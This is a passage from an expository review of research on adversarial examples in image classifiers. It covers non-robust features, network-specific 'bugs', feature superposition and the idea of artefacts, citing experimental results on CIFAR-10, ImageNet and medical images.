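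Critics also objected that the new classifier was only copying the old one, because its training labels came from the old one's mistakes. Information does pass from the old classifier to the new one, but only through the perturbations, and it still helps the new classifier identify photographs that neither network was trained on.

The result has held for medical images as well as everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version on five medical datasets at ε = 4. The new classifiers scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

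However, these patterns were less useful when the images changed. On unaltered tissue slides, an ordinary classifier scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. After alterations such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, the ordinary classifier's score fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one's to 45.78%. The chest X-rays were the only collection in which adversarial training didn't help with altered images. Mouton and colleagues used artificial alterations, so they don't know whether images from another hospital would have the same effect.

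### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by attacking one CIFAR-10 network while keeping ten others correct. The ten had the same design but different random starting weights. The attack minimises

L(f, x′, y′) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten other networks,

where f is the network under attack, y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants and y is the true one. The table compares this attack with a standard one at ε = 8. For the last two columns, Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that moves every image to the next class.

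| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a newly trained network | New classifier gives the true label | New classifier gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new classifier learned the visible content, so it mislabelled almost everything. These perturbations exploited quirks of one network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. Even the standard perturbations gave a weaker result in Nakkiran's experiment than in the original, because the new classifier relied on the visible content more often than on the faint patterns.

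Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones. Each pixel had a little random noise, and 10% of the 10,000 training images had the wrong label. A classifier that checked whether the square was mostly dark would withstand changes of up to 45% of the pixel range. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but by the time it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.5% of the range could alter its answer for almost every test image. Brightness is the only feature that distinguishes the classes, and it is robust, so the weakness came from the wrong labels and the way the network fitted them.

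Another objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For example, a feature could be the sum of a measure of furriness and a detector for some kind of static that never occurs in photographs. On photographs, this feature is as useful as furriness alone, but an attacker can reverse it by adding static. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though the static detector has never predicted anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but point out that such features couldn't have produced their results, because a classifier that learned to rely on the static would gain nothing on test photographs, which don't contain any.

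In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and his coauthors say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing the bugs would still leave the useful but fragile patterns for attackers to exploit.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how many adversarial examples are bugs. For each CIFAR-10 network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different starting weights, then measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They divided this change by the usual difference in average output between clean images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would, while a result near 0 means it works only on the network it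 was made to attack.

The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a result below 0.1. "Flat training" is sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that still work well when changed slightly.

| Classifier | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Flat training | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
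| Adversarially trained | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

Most of the faintest perturbations exploited bugs, but almost none of those at ε = 8 did for ordinary networks. The 2014 panda perturbation changed pixels by only about one step, so it may have exploited a bug, though the image was larger and the network was different.

Flat training removed many of the bugs without making the useful patterns harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took about 3 steps per value with or without flat training, compared with 13 after adversarial training. The bugs and the ease of manipulating useful patterns therefore seem to be at least partly separate weaknesses.

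The method assumes that whatever fools all five networks comes from the data, but networks of the same design could also be fooled by a quirk they share. Crawford and colleagues support the assumption by showing that a new classifier learns almost nothing from perturbations made not to transfer between networks. With these perturbations, accuracy in the random version of the relabelling experiment fell from 62.0% to 11.3%.

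### Whether the patterns help in other kinds of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that a pattern is a real feature just because it predicts labels. For example, if someone stamped a meaningless mark on every training picture of a dog, a classifier would learn to look for the mark. The researchers think a truly useful feature should also help in other kinds of learning.

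They built two versions of CIFAR-10 using a method from Ilyas and colleagues. The method takes an unrelated picture, changes it until it produces nearly the same response in a classifier's last hidden layer as a chosen training image, and gives it that image's label. The changes add mostly robust features if the classifier was adversarially trained, and mostly non-robust features if it was trained in the ordinary way. In the ordinary case, the picture still looks like the unrelated one.

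Li and colleagues trained networks on each version with labels and by three methods that don't use labels: recognising that two altered copies come from the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures.

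Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. This is good evidence that what a network learns depends on its task as well as on the photographs.

The results are weaker evidence that the patterns aren't real. Training a network to fill in hidden patches does little to make it track a faint pattern when a whole visible animal determines most of the missing pixels, so the network may fail to track the pattern even if it predicts the label very well. The stamped mark also differs from the patterns in the relabelling experiment, because those patterns were present in ordinary test photographs and the mark would not be.

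### Features that share neurons

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A common version of ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 numbers. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i is active to degree aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

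aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is small for most photographs because few features are active at once. But suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. The reading for feature j rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 even if feature j is absent.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer, the networks packed in more features and became easier to attack. After adversarial training, the networks packed in fewer. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), vulnerability in such models more than triples as superposition forms.

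The evidence from a full-sized ResNet-18 is less direct, because nobody can yet set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few separate features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of the network, which suggests that the features in those versions overlap less. A many-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128, so not all attacks may activate many more features.

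*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this work to non-robust features. In another small network, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training kept all 100 when features were rare enough. But the attack could move an input by a distance of roughly 1, and no weak feature was larger than 0.2. An attacker could therefore completely overwrite any weak feature, so keeping them would have helped the network little.

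Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task where the true label is whichever class has the most evidence in the input. They could recompute the label after every attack, so a genuine change of class never counted as an error. If E is the matrix that maps inputs to the hidden layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the original and target classes, the most effective perturbation is proportional to

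Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

Attacks that did not use this formula found nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network could keep the classes separate, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The formula explains less about image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last hidden layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded at ten dimensions, so overlap between the class directions can't be the main reason there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that these tests measured overlap only at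 the network's output, not among the features in its earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

They also expect such perturbations to lie off the manifold, because an attacker activates real features in combinations that natural images don't. On the dimpled manifold model, the perturbation is also mainly a step off the manifold, but it needn't use real features of the target class.

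### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested another possibility in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Some of the patterns may be artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable products of an instrument's interaction with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands it can use the shift to work out the train's speed.

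Buckner's closest analogy comes from signal processing. When engineers approximate a sudden jump with a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots the jump by about 9% of its height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but is misleading about the signal's height. In a heart recording, it could help with timing the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a dangerous error.

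Unlike a real property, an artefact wouldn't exist without the processing, but it is more than an error because it recurs and carries information. Buckner doesn't claim that all non-robust features are artefacts. Some could be real patterns that people can't perceive, like the extra colours that many birds see in one another's feathers.

Superposition is a useful test case because researchers know where the interference comes from. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, when the evidence for each class was independent, the arrangement of the classes differed between training runs, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. This interference carried no information about the data and didn't recur between runs, so it was closer to one of Nakkiran's bugs than to an artefact.

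When the classes were strongly correlated, separate networks arranged them in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. The arrangement was also consistent in the CIFAR-10 networks with two dimensions, where the overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.99 across training runs. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. In one case, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". This interference meets Buckner's description because it recurs, reflects real resemblances between classes, and misleads anyone who takes the higher ship score as a sign of a ship.

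Buckner admits that whether something counts as an artefact may depend on what people want to use it for. He recommends checking whether quite different methods find the same pattern, because a pattern that only one method finds is more likely to be an artefact. Li and colleagues' comparison works as a check of this kind, and its results make it more plausible that at least some non-robust features are artefacts.

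### Whether possibility matters here

What a classifier has learned depends very little on whether adversarial images are possible. The relabelled images may well lie outside the set of natural images, yet a new classifier learned from their perturbations to recognise ordinary ones. An image outside that set can therefore contain a pattern that helps classify natural images, and an error on it can reveal more than how the network extrapolates.

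An adversarial example can also be a possible input even when the network's error on it doesn't reflect a pattern in the data. In Nakkiran's black and white squares, the perturbation was a tenth of the size of the random noise. About 95% of the altered pixel values would still lie within the range of that noise, and the attacker could probably leave the other pixels unchanged. The altered square would then be a possible input even in the strict sense that the source of the data could have produced it. The network's error on it would still come from memorising wrong labels.

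The extrapolation argument is more convincing for images far from any photograph, such as the static that fills the very high-dimensional sets of images networks accept. But even there, it is more convincing because no training image constrained the network's answer, which researchers can investigate without deciding whether static is a possible input.

The probability of different inputs matters to anyone who wants to rely on what a classifier has learned. The faint patterns in tissue slides improved accuracy on slides like those used in training but probably reduced it on blurred or compressed ones, so a hospital needs to know which kind of slide it will have.

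The patterns also complicate Browne and Swift's account of explanation. The redness of one pixel may mean nothing to a person, but thousands of faint changes together can be good evidence of a class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers use such evidence, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. An explanation that mentions only ears and fur would omit part of the reason for the classifier's answer, even for an unaltered photograph.
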